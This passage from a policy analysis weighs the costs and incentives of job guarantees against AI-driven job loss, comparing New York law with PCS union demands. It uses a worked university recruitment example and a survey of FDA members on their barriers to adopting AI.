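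| New York, original wording | Job loss from AI; moving current or future duties to AI | One-off disclosure of automated systems to the legislature | Protects the work that a future employee would have done |
| New York, since February 2026 | Job loss from AI; moving current duties to AI | Annual list of tools used for employment decisions | Unclear, especially if nobody is doing the work |
| PCS demands on AI | Job losses, redundancies and downgrades from AI; new systems without union agreement | Job impact assessment and other documents | Not mentioned |
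| PCS demands in the strike ballot | Compulsory redundancies; job-cut programmes | None | Protected only where a job-cut programme would have closed them |

A guarantee against compulsory redundancies would still let departments shrink through attrition and voluntary exits. Ending job-cut programmes would restrict those methods too and cost the government far more.

### What guarantees cost

Managers object that such guarantees lock in costs. The Manhattan Institute makes the same case, arguing that AI saves most when it takes over routine work that employees now do, which New York law forbids. It also expects managers to avoid some uses that the law allows, because a manager who misjudges an unclear rule may face a legal dispute, while the benefits of a successful project are spread across the public. The institute accepts, however, that the law is too recent for firm conclusions about its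 effects.

The cost of a job guarantee depends on whether it protects people, posts or tasks. In the recruitment example, the university saves £39,000 over three years if it is allowed to dismiss someone. Promising not to dismiss anyone costs it £3,000 if it can redeploy the person, or £15,000 if it has to wait a year for a resignation. With turnover of 5%, the savings from people leaving would not cover the cost of the software within the three years, so the promise could cost the full £39,000.

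Promising to keep all eight posts costs the full £39,000 in any case, though the university could still buy the tool and use the freed hours for other work. A ban on moving tasks to AI removes that option too, so the university and the public lose the extra hours. The objection is therefore much stronger against guarantees of tasks or posts than against a promise not to dismiss anyone.

More capable AI would make even that promise expensive. If agents halved the recruitment service's work, it would need only four people. At 12% turnover, attrition would take more than five years to remove the other four posts, because fewer people leave each year as the team shrinks. Managers could reduce this risk by limiting the guarantee to a few years, but staff would then know when their protection ended.

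Unions and their allies argue that staff who feel secure in their jobs are more willing to reveal what AI could do. Clerks often know better than managers which tasks follow a fixed pattern. But someone who points out that software could do most of their job may lose it, so they have good reason to keep quiet. If a job guarantee persuades staff to speak up, the employer may find savings it would otherwise have missed.

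The available evidence gives this reply only limited support. Otto and Donaghy asked FDA members who had not used AI to improve their team's work why they had not done so:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Lack of technical skills | 36% |
| Worry about risks to the public | 36% |
| No access to the right technology | 33% |
| No time | 30% |
| Worry about the effect on their own job | 13% |
| No reward for doing it | 10% |

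For this group, training and better software would probably do more than a job guarantee. But most respondents whose grade is known were fairly senior, and clerks have more reason to fear for their jobs. Some respondents may also not want to admit to protecting their own jobs. The survey did not ask respondents whether they had hidden tasks that AI could do, or compare offices with and without a guarantee.

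Bonuses might also work. Otto and Donaghy propose them for people who complete digital projects successfully. A bonus could persuade a manager whose own post is safe, but it would have to be very large to persuade a clerk to help automate their own job.

Staff also have to believe that a guarantee will protect them. New York's ban on job loss and PCS's demands on AI cover only losses that AI causes. A university could promise that nobody will lose a job to AI, then make the same people redundant a year later because of a deficit, without breaking its promise. A guarantee against compulsory redundancies for any reason would protect staff in both cases, but it is the hardest kind for an institution with a deficit to give.
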